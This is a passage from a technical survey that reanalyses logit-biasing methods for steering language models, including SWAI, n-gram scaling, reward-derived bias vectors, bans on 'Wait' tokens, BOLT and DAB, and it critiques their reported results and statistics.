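Suppose a model has to continue "The company was" and considers only four words, whose probabilities are invented for this example. "Very" and "big" are on the elementary list, and "being" and "largely" are on the advanced list.

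| Next word | Unsteered | Steered to elementary | Steered to advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| being | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| very | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| largely | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| big | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark also adds a small bias to a large part of the vocabulary at every step. SWAI sorts the tokens by score instead of at random, so the small shifts add up to a style. This explains why a bias of 1.5 is enough for SWAI, although a bias of 2 had no visible effect in Yang and Klein's test with a list of fantasy words. Their words were seldom among the likely candidates, whereas SWAI always raises 50 tokens. If those 50 hold half of the probability, the bias increases their share to 82%.

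SWAI is also less prone to repetition than a topic list, because it mostly raises the probability of function words, punctuation and other common tokens, which any text repeats. An and colleagues turned on a repetition control for sequences of three tokens, so the absence of loops isn't due to SWAI alone.

If only ten candidates have a positive score, always raising half of the candidates also gives the bonus to 40 tokens that are irrelevant to the attribute or count against it. Raising only tokens above a minimum score could avoid this, but would leave some steps unsteered.

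SWAI's score s makes nearly the same comparison as the expert and anti-expert in DExperts, but it uses each token's overall frequency in the two collections rather than its probability given the text so far. SWAI therefore needs no training and no extra pass through a model, but "good" gets the same score after "The film was" as after "The film was not". Developers can't reproduce the method with OpenAI's logit_bias setting, because the tokens SWAI raises depend on the candidates at each step.

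### Results for reading level and politeness

An and colleagues tested SWAI on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models rewrote news articles to test control of reading level, and wrote requests of up to 50 tokens to test control of politeness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model also from 2024, then assigned each text to one of three levels. Accuracy is the share of texts assigned to the intended level.

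| Method | Reading level, 8B | Perplexity | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Perplexity | Politeness, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 28.9% | 56.7% | 18.6 | 49.5% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 37.7% | 22.1% | 52.0 | 15.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 15.6 | 71.4% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 71.1% | 77.2% | 25.9 | 79.2% |

SWAI had the highest accuracy in all four tests. On reading level, it led by a very wide margin, and its texts also had the lowest perplexity. On politeness, DExperts came within 8 or 9 percentage points of SWAI's accuracy with much lower perplexity, and on the larger model prompting also had lower perplexity than SWAI.

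The result for prompting is weak evidence about the chat models that most people use, because both Llama models were base versions, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model asked to write at an intermediate level may continue the text of the request instead of doing what it asks. Testing SWAI against a prompt on an instruction-tuned model would show whether word scores add anything to what users can already get by asking.

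GeDi and DExperts need trained judging models, and An and colleagues give no details of how they trained theirs. The original studies used versions of GPT-2, which divides text into different tokens from Llama, so new judging models were needed, and the methods' results depend on how good those models are. GeDi had controlled sentiment with 96% accuracy on GPT-2 XL. In An and colleagues' tests, it produced the correct level of politeness 22% of the time on one model and 16% on the other, which is worse than random guessing. Three levels are also an awkward fit for methods that steer towards one side of a contrast, since neither "intermediate" nor "neutral" has an obvious opposite.

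For DExperts on reading level, another statistic suggests that the test was faulty. Cohen's κ measures how far the labels from the judge, GPT-4o, agree with the targets beyond chance, and it is exactly 0.000 for both models. Together with the published precision and recall, this means that either GPT-4o gave every text the same level or every text had the same target. The figures fit the second explanation, unless the precision and recall columns are swapped. The accuracy of 35% therefore can't establish that DExperts is poor at controlling reading level, though it may be.

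The baselines also seem to have produced far fewer texts than SWAI. All eight accuracy figures for GeDi and DExperts match whole numbers of texts out of 77, and the four for prompting match whole numbers out of 97. SWAI's 84.5% fits 1,268 out of 1,500. With 77 texts, the 68.8% for DExperts has a standard error of about 5 points, so its 8-point gap to SWAI on politeness could be chance, but the 49-point gap on reading level is too large for that.

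### Does the score table do the steering?

An and colleagues replaced the score table with an incorrect one and left everything else the same. In one version, they shuffled the scores among the tokens. In another, they used the table for a different level, such as the advanced table when the target was elementary.

They measured accuracy separately for each level, counting a text as correct for "elementary" if the target and the judgement were both elementary or if neither was. Guessing among three equally common levels would score 56% on this measure, while SWAI's overall accuracy implies an average of about 90%. Shuffling the table lowered these accuracies by 28 to 46 points, roughly to the level of guessing. With the advanced table, accuracy for elementary text fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, so the model consistently wrote text of the wrong level. On politeness, shuffling lowered accuracy by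 25 to 36 points and swapping lowered it by about 50.

This is the strongest evidence for SWAI. It shows that the scores determine the direction of the steering, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone trained the baselines.

GPT-4o might have recognised the levels by their length, because the software allowed up to 650 tokens for elementary texts, 800 for intermediate and 1,000 for advanced ones. The shuffled runs had the same limits, and GPT-4o could hardly tell their levels apart, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, a shuffled table may produce odd text, and GPT-4o had instructions to choose the lower level when corrupted text prevented a reliable judgement. That rule could hide an effect of length. Unsteered texts with the three length limits would be a cleaner test.

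In another analysis, An and colleagues counted how many of the generated tokens were among the 100, 500 or 1,000 most typical of each label. The share of tokens typical of the target rose, and the shares for the other labels stayed the same or fell. They read the fall as a sign that SWAI steers in a particular direction instead of boosting unusual vocabulary in general. But the scores compare each label with all the others, so a token that is typical of advanced text tends to score low for elementary text. When the target is elementary text, the method raises the probability of competing tokens, so the share of advanced tokens should fall. The count confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show whether readers would notice a difference.

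### How sensitive the result is to δ

On the reading-level task with the larger model, accuracy rose from 64.7% at a δ of 1.0 to 84.5% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of coherence that comes with stronger steering. Because the fall was gradual, they conclude that δ does not need careful tuning for each task.

The lower end of the range contradicts this, since reducing δ by half a point lowered accuracy by 20 points. The sweep also covered only one attribute and one model. The main result uses the best of the four settings tested, so its accuracy benefits from that selection. SWAI's lead on reading level is far too large for this to matter. For politeness, it would help to know whether DExperts was tuned in a similar way.

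Still, SWAI degrades less suddenly than a constant bias on a topic list, probably partly because of its limit of 100 candidates. With this limit, a bias of 2.5 multiplies a token's odds by 12 only if the token was already fairly likely.

### What GPT-4o was looking for

The instructions for GPT-4o, the politeness judge, list cues that should raise the rating, including greetings, thanks, apologies, "please" and softening words such as "could" and "would". SWAI's polite table contains "Hi", "Hello", "Thanks", "sorry", "please", "could" and "Would", so the software raised the probability of words that should also raise the rating under those instructions.

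The cues are reasonable, since thanking someone usually makes a request more polite. But a judge with a checklist can't easily tell a considerate request from one with "thanks" in the wrong place. Steering towards impoliteness is the fairer test, because other cues on the checklist, such as blaming the reader or giving a direct command, depend less on single words, and the impolite table contains mostly "why", "not" and "did".

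GPT-4o was also less confident in its politeness labels for SWAI's texts than for the prompted ones. An and colleagues suggest that SWAI expresses politeness in more natural and varied ways. But GPT-4o was instructed to report low confidence when the cues were weak or mixed, so the politeness cues in SWAI's texts may instead have been weaker or more mixed.

The overlap is smaller for reading level. The judge, GPT-4o, had to look for short sentences, repetition and basic connectors in elementary text, and for dense phrases and precise verbs in advanced text. The elementary table does contain "because" and "But", and the advanced one contains "however" and "though". GPT-4o also had to disregard code, templates and leftover instructions, and to treat truncated or scrambled sentences as noise. Like the instructions in *Steering Without Breaking*, these rules keep the label separate from the quality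 of the text, so a text can count as a success even if it is too poorly written to use in a class.

For some levels of an attribute, GPT-4o recognised the level more reliably in the steered texts than in the original human-written articles and requests. An and colleagues describe this as a cleaner expression of the attribute. It could equally be a caricature, in which every sentence contains cues that human writers use only occasionally. Human evaluation could help decide between these interpretations, but An and colleagues leave it to future work.

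In another test, the models received only one or two opening sentences and continued the text freely. The larger model hit the intended reading level in 83% of cases for both elementary and advanced text, and in 68% for intermediate. The intermediate figure is surprisingly high for a table with so little content. One explanation is that GPT-4o had to choose "intermediate" whenever the signs of the other two levels weren't strong enough, so text with little steering could also be classified as intermediate.

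In the published elementary example on the subject of "Amazon", the bias favoured plain phrases such as "Logging is not good", and both "not" and "good" rank high on the elementary list. The text also states that rainforest "does not exist only in Africa" and adds that there are others in other parts of Africa. The scores helped make the sentences easy to read, but they did not make the information useful to a learner.

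The advanced example sets environmentalists against capitalists and uses words such as "prosperity" and "inhabitants", while the intermediate one is about the history of the name and the company that adopted it. Three random texts would differ in subject anyway, but a list that favours "revenue" over "money" also favours the subjects in which people write "revenue". This makes it hard to change the level of a text without changing its content.

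### Toxicity and the word "woman"

In the toxicity test, the models had to write toxic text for some prompts and harmless text for others. An and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of texts judged toxic that were meant to be toxic) and recall (the share of texts meant to be toxic that were judged toxic). DExperts seems to have a small lead, with an F1 of 0.585, compared with 0.552 for SWAI, 0.461 for GeDi and 0.010 for prompting.

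The four figures aren't comparable, however. For prompting and SWAI, the published F1 follows from the precision and recall for toxic texts alone. The figures for GeDi and DExperts can only be explained as averages of the F1 for toxic texts and the F1 for harmless texts. The percentages also imply how many texts each method probably produced, and the table gives both kinds of F1 for every method, calculated from these counts.

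| Method | Texts | Meant to be toxic | Judged toxic among these | Accuracy | Accuracy if no text were toxic | F1, toxic texts | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 400 | 200 | 1 | 50.3% | 50.0% | 0.010 | 0.339 |
| GeDi | 78 | 39 | 7 or 34 | 52.6% | 50.0% | 0.275 or 0.648 | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 78 | 20 | 4 | 76.9% | 74.4% | 0.308 | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 300 | 104 | 40 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 0.552 | 0.704 |

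SWAI did better than DExperts on both measures. The accuracy figures are similar only because the DExperts test contained fewer requests for toxic text, so a model that never wrote any would have scored 74%. The estimate for DExperts is also very uncertain because it is based on 20 such requests.

The test shows almost nothing about whether SWAI can make text less toxic, which is what developers usually want. By the same counts, one of the 196 texts generated with SWAI to be harmless was toxic, compared with none of the 200 produced by prompting. The test didn't use a set of prompts that often lead to toxic text, so there was little toxicity to remove.

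SWAI's score table is more informative on this point than its results. As expected, much of the toxic list consists of insults and sexual terms, but the highest-scoring word is "you", and "her" is sixth with a score of 29.19. "Black" (15.40) and "woman" (15.32) score about the same as "dumb" (15.24). "Women", "man", "she" and "him" are also in the top 50.

None of these words is toxic. They score highly because toxic sentences in the collection often address someone or describe women and their bodies, while the harmless sentences are more often about companies, officials and percentages. When SWAI steers away from toxicity, "woman" will usually be in the lower half of the candidates, so its probability falls by a factor of 4.5 relative to candidates in the upper half. This happens whether the sentence is obscene or is about a woman who founded a company. The words "government", "million"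 and "officials" are near the top of the harmless list, so the steered text may also drift towards the style of a news report.

Gehman and colleagues' vocabulary shifting raised the same suspicion, because it also learned its biases from documents sorted by toxicity scores. With SWAI, anyone can check by reading its word list, and can delete "woman" from it. This is harder with DExperts, because its judging models may have learned the same association without storing it in one place.

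The difference between the tables comes largely from the labelled texts. OneStopEnglish contains the same articles at every level, so their subjects mostly cancel out and the scores reflect how the writers simplified them. Toxic and harmless sentences from the web are not paired this way. Better toxicity scores would require pairs of sentences about the same people, one abusive and one not.

### Adding the previous words

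A score for single tokens ignores word order. An n-gram model captures some of it by counting how often each token follows a particular token or pair of tokens. It can learn from *Don Quixote* that "knight" often comes before "errant", which a table of single-token frequencies can't show.

Messner and Lippincott (2025), in *Transferring Extreme Subword Style Using Ngram Model-Based Logit Scaling*, used n-gram statistics to transfer unusual styles at the subword level. To set the control strength, they increase the steering and measure the text's perplexity under both the original model and a version that includes the n-gram statistics. They look for the setting that minimises perplexity under the modified version while perplexity under the original approaches that of text by the target author or character. This avoids rewarding text that is more predictable than the target's own. They report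 that the method kept the text fluent, though their evidence for its success is perplexity, which they also used to set the strength.

The TinyLlama experiment was far less successful. The researchers built n-gram models of one to three tokens from *Don Quixote*, news texts and abstracts of scientific papers. They steered the 1.1-billion-parameter model with each at strengths λ from 0 to 1. Only *Don Quixote* at λ = 0.1 improved the results. The text's perplexity under the n-gram model, which measures distance from the book's style, fell by 24.7%, and its perplexity under TinyLlama fell by 51.4%. Most other settings made both figures worse, and high values of λ produced incoherent text. Prompting and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, both worked better.

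The update rule, as the researchers describe it, lowers the logits of tokens that followed the current context in the book and leaves all other tokens unchanged. For each token that the n-gram model has seen in that context, the software adds λ times the log of the token's probability to its logit, and the log of a probability below 1 is negative. This is a simpler problem than the one the researchers identified. They concluded that steering with n-gram statistics is fragile because the statistics cover too little context.

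The table uses invented probabilities and one n-gram model to show the effect after the word "the". The last two columns give the factor by which the rule multiplies each token's weight before the probabilities are rescaled.

| Next token | Probability in the book | Log | Factor at λ = 0.1 | Factor at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| barber | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
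| laptop | Not found | – | 1 | 1 |

The rule is meant to make the text sound like Cervantes, but it penalises "knight" and "barber" and not "laptop". Giving every unseen token a small probability would correct this. If "laptop" had a probability of 0.00001, its factor at λ = 1 would also be 0.00001, and the factor for "knight" would be 5,000 times as large.

The published samples look like the work of the faulty rule. They all continue the sentence "I still remember the moment when everything began to change", and each has its own perplexity under the n-gram model:

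| λ | Perplexity under the n-gram model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | A friend comforts the narrator |
| 0.2 | 646 | The narrator finds a rose |
| 0.4 | 393 | The same lines about rain, sand and waves, over and over |
| 0.6 | 2,632 | A film script set in a kitchen, with one line repeated |
| 0.8 | 5,078 | A film script set in a kitchen, with a phone call |
| 1.0 | 6,827 | A film script set in a kitchen, with a choking mother |
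| Prompt naming Cervantes, no steering | 172 | A knight with a long beard and a sword |

If the rule raised the book's words, a higher λ should bring the text closer to the n-gram model's predictions, even if the text made less sense. Above λ = 0.4, the text instead moved steadily further from the book. The fall at 0.4 comes from a text stuck in a loop, so it isn't evidence of a better style. The improvement at λ = 0.1 may have a similar cause, because TinyLlama's own perplexity fell by half, and repetition easily lowers perplexity.

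The program may have used a correct version of the rule even though the written description is wrong. If so, the results are evidence about one small model and three collections of text. If the program follows the description, the experiment mostly tested the effect of discouraging a style, and its failure doesn't show whether n-gram statistics can encourage one. The good results for prompting and LoRA are valid either way, since neither used the rule.

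Even with the sign corrected, adding the log-probabilities of an n-gram model of *Don Quixote* would also favour words that have nothing to do with Cervantes, such as "the" and "of", because they are common in any English book. SWAI avoids this problem by subtracting a token's log-odds in the other texts. Subtracting the log-probabilities of an n-gram model of ordinary English would similarly remove most of the effect.

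## Biases learned from a reward or a classifier

Counting words shows how labelled texts differ but doesn't show which words lead a model to a better result. For example, "therefore" may be common in correct solutions to mathematics problems without helping a model find one. Cohen and colleagues had a model write many solutions, scored each one and used the scores to calculate a bias for every token in the vocabulary. They then added the same list of biases, called a bias vector, at every step. BOLT and DAB instead use a classifier to set a different bias at each position in the text.

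### The ideal bias for a reward

A reward r is a number that scores a finished text, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues look for the steered model that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(steered ‖ original)

The second term penalises departures from the original model, and τ sets the size of the penalty. For each prompt, the best solution gives a complete text y the probability

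p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / constant

where p₀ is its probability under the original model. To get the probability of the next token, one adds up p* over all complete texts that begin with the current prefix and a candidate token x. The probability of the prefix is the same for every candidate and drops out, which leaves

p*(x | prefix) ∝ p₀(x | prefix) × Z(prefix, x)

Z(prefix, x) is the average of e^(r/τ) over the texts that the original model would write if it continued from x. The ideal bias for x is therefore log Z(prefix, x).

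Suppose τ is 0.5, so a correct answer counts as e², or 7.4, and a wrong one as 1. If 60% of the continuations after one token are correct, Z is 4.8 for that token. If 30% are correct after another token, Z is 2.9. The first token should get a bias 0.5 higher than the second.

In their accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues used a stricter reward, 0 for a correct answer and −∞ for a wrong one. A correct answer then counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, whatever τ is. Z becomes the probability that the answer will be correct, so the correction is the same one that Bayes' rule gives.

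### When one vector is enough

The ideal bias depends on the prompt and on the text so far. A fixed vector can equal it only if the logarithm splits into two parts:

log Z(prompt, prefix, x) = δ(x) + c(prompt, prefix)

The first part depends only on the token. The second depends only on the context, so it is the same for all candidates and cancels out. The software can therefore add δ everywhere.

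The table shows two pairs of contexts, with invented probabilities that the final answer will be correct.

| Context | First candidate | Second candidate | Difference in ideal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, after the answer | End of text: 0.80 | "Question": 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Hard problem, after the answer | End of text: 0.20 | "Question": 0.10 | 0.69 |
| "2 + 2 =" | "4": 0.90 | "5": 0.05 | 2.89 |
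| "2 + 3 =" | "4": 0.05 | "5": 0.90 | −2.89 |

In the first pair, stopping is twice as good as starting a new question in both contexts, so a single vector can represent the preference exactly. In the second pair, the better digit depends on the sum, so any fixed preference for "4" or "5" makes one of the two cases worse. A fixed vector can therefore make a model more likely to stop after its answer, but it can't help with the arithmetic.

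### Estimating the vector

When the split is only approximate, Cohen and colleagues aim for the average of Z over all contexts. In principle, they could insert each token at random positions, let the model finish the text and record the rewards. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this would take far too long. They instead let the model write normally, pick n positions at random from the results and calculate

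Ẑ(x) = (1/n) × Σ e^(r/τ) / p₀(x | prefix)

where the sum covers the positions at which the model wrote x. Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that the model writes some tokens much more often than others. A token with a probability of 0.1% turns up at about one such position in 1,000, so each appearance in a correct solution counts as 1,000. For the MATH benchmark, the model wrote 64 solutions per training problem, and the software sampled 128 positions from each.

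The bias is then

δ(x) = log(α + Ẑ(x)) − average over the vocabulary

The small constant α keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero and reduces the effect of weak evidence. Cohen and colleagues chose its value by testing several on separate problems.

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy for rare tokens. If the model writes a token once where its probability was one in a million, that single appearance counts as a million. In the published vector statistics, only 28.5% of the vocabulary ever appeared at a sampled position. The other tokens got an estimate of 0, even though inserting them might often have done no harm.

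### What the guarantee covers

Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement from a fixed vector. Let R be the range of the reward and T the number of tokens in a text. V₀ measures how much the reward varies between the model's answers to the same prompt, as a variance averaged over prompts. Suppose that after every prefix the vector differs from the ideal correction by at most ε, ignoring the context part. Then

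average reward gained ≥ (V₀ / R) × (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

The first term is a lower bound on the gain from the ideal correction. It is zero if all the model's answers to the same prompt get the same reward, since there are then no better answers to favour. The second term is an upper bound on how much the fixed vector loses by ignoring the context.

With a reward of 0 or 1, V₀ can't exceed 0.25, the value for a model that answers every question correctly half the time. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the second term is 11.2 × ε. The formula therefore guarantees a gain only if ε is below 0.25 / 11.2, or about 0.02.

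This condition is very strict because ε is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for all tokens. A token's odds can be off by at most about 2% if it has all the error, and each bias can be off by at most 0.00006 if the error is spread evenly over Llama 3.1's vocabulary. In the example of the two sums, the best fixed vector has an ε of at least 2.0, about 90 times the limit.

A vector that fails this test may still help, because the formula weights errors on unlikely tokens as heavily as errors on likely ones, even though an error on a token the model would never write has almost no effect on the text.

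The guarantee also doesn't apply to the accuracy experiments, because it requires a reward with a finite range and the reward in those experiments goes down to −∞. The derivation of the ideal correction still works, because it uses e^(r/τ), which is 0 or 1. For length, Cohen and colleagues used the reward ln(T / length), which ranges from 0 to 6.9 for texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The guarantee covers this reward, with the same limit on ε, but it ensures only that the text is shorter, not that the answers are correct.

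### Accuracy and length

The accuracy tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with greedy decoding. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K grade-school word problems, and GPQA difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Questions | Unsteered | With the bias vector | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.3% | 33.1% | 142 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 33.9% | 34.8% | 12 |
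| GPQA | 45 | 22.2% | 28.9% | 3 |

Only the gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would produce. The gain on GPQA, which seems to be the largest, amounts to three questions, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

Cohen and colleagues compared the vector with LoRA fine-tuning by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from the relative rewards of several answers to the same question. Fine-tuning changed about 10 million parameters and gave better results overall, though on GPQA it scored 31.1%, only one question more than the vector. They also tried a vector with only 32 different biases, each shared by a group of tokens with similar spellings or meanings. On GPQA it scored 24.4%, one question more than the unsteered model.

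For length, they tested three models on MATH. They used separate validation problems to choose settings that kept accuracy close to the unsteered model's. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer.

| Model | Unsteered | With the bias vector | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The vector shortened Llama's answers by 8% and Gemma's by 5%, and had no visible effect on Qwen3's. The software capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and Qwen3 must have reached that limit on almost every problem, so even shortening an answer from 3,000 tokens to 2,000 would not have changed the measured average.

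Fine-tuning was far more effective than the vector, partly because its reward was different. It gave 1,024 / length for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a correct six-token answer with no working received about 170 times the reward of a correct 1,024-token solution. The vector's reward did not depend on correctness, so only the choice of settings could protect accuracy. Cohen and colleagues show that, for Llama, increasing the compression at first shortened the answers without harm but eventually made the model stop too early.

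### A short list of stopping words

The published accuracy vector has 128,256 entries, but very few of them matter. Its lowest bias is −0.00025. Since the biases average zero, the amounts by which they exceed this minimum add up to only about 32, equivalent to eight tokens with a bias of 4. Nearly 99% of the entries are too small to change a token's odds by more than about 0.2%.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much the vector changed the log-probability of each token that the steered model wrote. It made 137 tokens more likely and 5,602 less likely. The end-of-text marker and "Problem" form the group with the largest average increase. Both end the answer, because the prompts have the form "Problem: … Answer: …" and the software stops generating when the model begins another problem. Other promoted tokens include "Answer", "final" and "Since".

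"Question", "Examples", "Explanation" and "Lesson" are among the most strongly suppressed tokens. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a learned tendency to avoid drifting into a new exercise or an imitation of a teaching website. But the vector's negative biases are all negligible, so these words must lose probability because their competitors gain it. Suppose the model has finished an answer and gives the end-of-text marker and "Question" a probability of 30% each. A bias of 3 on the marker raises it to 90% and reduces "Question" to 4%, without any bias on "Question". The long list of suppressed words therefore mostly shows which words compete with the promoted ones.

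The length vector similarly favours a single line break over a blank line, a formula within a sentence over one on its own line, and "Use" over "Using", which tends to begin a longer derivation. It also makes "Check" less likely, so it may remove a useful check along with unnecessary text.

Some of the promoted words are probably noise. "Personal", "User" and "Skill" are near the top for both rewards but have no obvious connection to mathematics. The largest increase in the accuracy vector, 2.84, also looks too high. If this vector is the one for MATH, the value of α implies that inserting the token at a random position would lead to a correct answer at least 84% of the time, compared with the model's usual 30%.

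These patterns suggest that much of the accuracy gain comes from the form of the answers. GSM8K is far easier than MATH, yet the unsteered model scored only 34% on it, so something other than mathematical ability probably lowered its score. The scoring software extracts a final answer and counts the response as wrong if it can't find one. A model that continues into another exercise after solving the first can lose credit for a correct solution. Counting the unreadable answers with and without the vector would show how much of the gain comes from this problem. It would also be useful to compare the vector with a prompt that tells the model to give one answer and stop.

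### Suppressing "Wait"

A person can also choose words to shorten a model's answers. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they check a result or try another approach. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned such words to see whether the models needed them.

The researchers ran the model QwQ-32B on the problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times and picked out the words that most often marked a change of direction. The list includes "wait", "alternatively", "hmm", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again". For each model, the software finds every token that contains one of these words, and the researchers remove unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During generation, the software sets the logits of the matches that remain to a large negative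 number.

The table compares three reasoning models with and without the ban. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy with ban | Tokens | Tokens with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
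| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The ban shortened the reasoning by 13% to 31%, with no consistent effect on accuracy. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so five runs give 150 answers, and a change of 2 percentage points is three answers. The tests can rule out a collapse in accuracy, but they are too small to rule out a slight loss.

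The ban shortened the answers of two models that reason about images, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking by 40% to 60% and QvQ-72B-Preview by 21% to 30%. Both models also became less accurate on all four image tests, by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. This weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that the method shortens answers by 27% to 51% without making the models less useful.

Removing the reasoning altogether hurt accuracy much more. When Wang and colleagues tested a prompt designed to make the models skip it, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. On an earlier version of QwQ, they also compared the ban with O1-Pruner, which trains a model to reason more briefly. O1-Pruner cut the average length on AIME 2024 from 8,979 to 4,289 tokens but lowered accuracy from 42% to 33%. The ban cut the length to 5,764 tokens and left accuracy at 42%.

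The models could still check their work with the words banned. In one published solution, Qwen3-32B discarded an invalid root of an equation immediately, without writing "Wait". The words are therefore only a proxy for unnecessary checking. Banning them seems to make the model less likely to start another round of checks, though a single solution is weak evidence of how the ban works.

Another possible reason is that each use of these words makes further uses more likely. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting one "wait" into the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made further ones 100 times more probable. Penalising "wait", "hmm", "but" and similar words saved about 1,000 tokens per response, with little loss of accuracy at any level of difficulty.

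Cohen and colleagues' length vector made some of the same words less likely, including "But" and "Check", although nobody had listed them. The vector shortened Llama's answers by 77 tokens each, while the ban cut thousands of tokens from the reasoning models' answers. The reasoning models had far more text to cut and a much higher limit of 32,768 tokens.

### BOLT: a separate bias at each position

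A fixed vector works for stopping words because stopping is appropriate in many similar places. Sentiment depends more on context, as the example of "The film was not" showed. *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) therefore gives each position in a text its own bias vector and adjusts these vectors until the finished text passes a classifier. A 20-token text from GPT-2 requires about a million biases, although the software stores them in a more compact form.

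With L for the length of the text and bₜ for the biases at position t, the software works as follows:

1. It writes the whole text, adding (1 − t/L) × bₜ to the model's logits at each position and taking the token with the highest score.
2. It calculates the text's energy, a score that is low when the text has the attribute and is fluent.
3. It calculates how a small change in each bias would affect the energy, and adjusts the biases to lower it.
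4. It writes the text again with the new biases, until the classifier is satisfied or the software reaches a maximum number of attempts.

The energy for sentiment is

E = −P(attribute | text) − λ × Σ P(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where the first probability comes from a classifier and the others from GPT-2 Large. The weight λ sets the importance of fluency. For keywords, a measure of overlap between the text and the keywords replaces the classifier.

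Step 3 is difficult because the software picks the token with the highest score, so a tiny change in a bias usually has no effect on the text and the gradient is zero. The software therefore uses the chosen token when it writes, but calculates the gradient as if the scores had passed through unchanged. The result, called a straight-through estimate, is inaccurate but usually points in a useful direction.

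The factor (1 − t/L) weakens the steering as the text goes on. Each word affects all later ones, so a positive word near the beginning already makes a positive ending more likely.

Liu and colleagues compared BOLT with three methods that also search for low-energy text but don't rewrite it from left to right. COLD and MuCola adjust all positions at once, while Mix and Match repeatedly proposes changes and accepts or rejects them. The researchers used each method to generate positive and negative continuations of 15 openings.

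| Method | Right sentiment (guiding classifier) | Right sentiment (outside classifier) | Right sentiment (people) | Chosen as most fluent | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61% | 55% | – | – | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| MuCola | 93% | 87% | 65% | 10% | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Mix and Match | 96% | 85% | 34% | 16% | 66.8 | 1.6 |
| BOLT | 96% | 80% | 57% | 74% | 8.1 | 13.8 |

BOLT was about 7 times as fast as COLD and 17 times as fast as MuCola, and people usually found its text more fluent. MuCola conveyed the intended sentiment more often, though one of its texts reads "The chicken, is a perfect, and very, very, very, very".

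The classifier that guided BOLT's rewriting found the right sentiment in 96% of the texts, while an outside classifier found it in 80% and people found it in only 57%.

The toxicity test shows a similar pattern. BOLT had the lowest average maximum toxicity, at 0.27, compared with 0.31 for MuCola, 0.34 for COLD and 0.40 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. But people saw almost no difference between the three methods, judging 15.5% to 16.9% of each method's texts to be toxic.

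BOLT worked less well when it had to include many keywords. It always included at least one of four topic words, with a perplexity of 8.9. When it had to include an average of 4.5 given words in a sentence, it used 99.2% of them, but perplexity rose to 34.6, higher than for COLD or MuCola. Meeting all the requirements took more rounds of adjustment, which moved the text further from what the model would have written.

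### DAB: a guide word at each position

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, attribute BOLT's difficulties to the way it adjusts the biases. Each adjustment is small, so later drafts change fewer and fewer words, and perplexity rises as the process continues. Their method, DAB, makes larger changes by choosing a guide word for each position and steering the model towards words with similar meanings:

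1. The model writes a first draft without any bias.
2. The software copies the draft and calculates, for each position, which replacement tokens would probably raise the classifier's score. It draws one of them at random, with better replacements more likely. The result is the guide sequence.
3. At each position, the software lowers the logit of every token in proportion to how far its word vector lies from the guide token's.
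4. The model writes a new draft with these biases, and the process repeats from step 2. At the end, the software keeps the draft with the best score.

With gₜ for the guide token at position t and v for the word vectors, the new logit of a token x is

logit(x) − wₜ × rₜ × ‖v(gₜ) − v(x)‖²

The factor rₜ scales the biases so that together they are as large as the model's own logits, and wₜ sets the control strength, which falls towards the end of the text, as in BOLT. The guide sequence may be ungrammatical, but the model writes the text, so it can choose a related word that fits the sentence, or ignore the guide where nothing similar fits.

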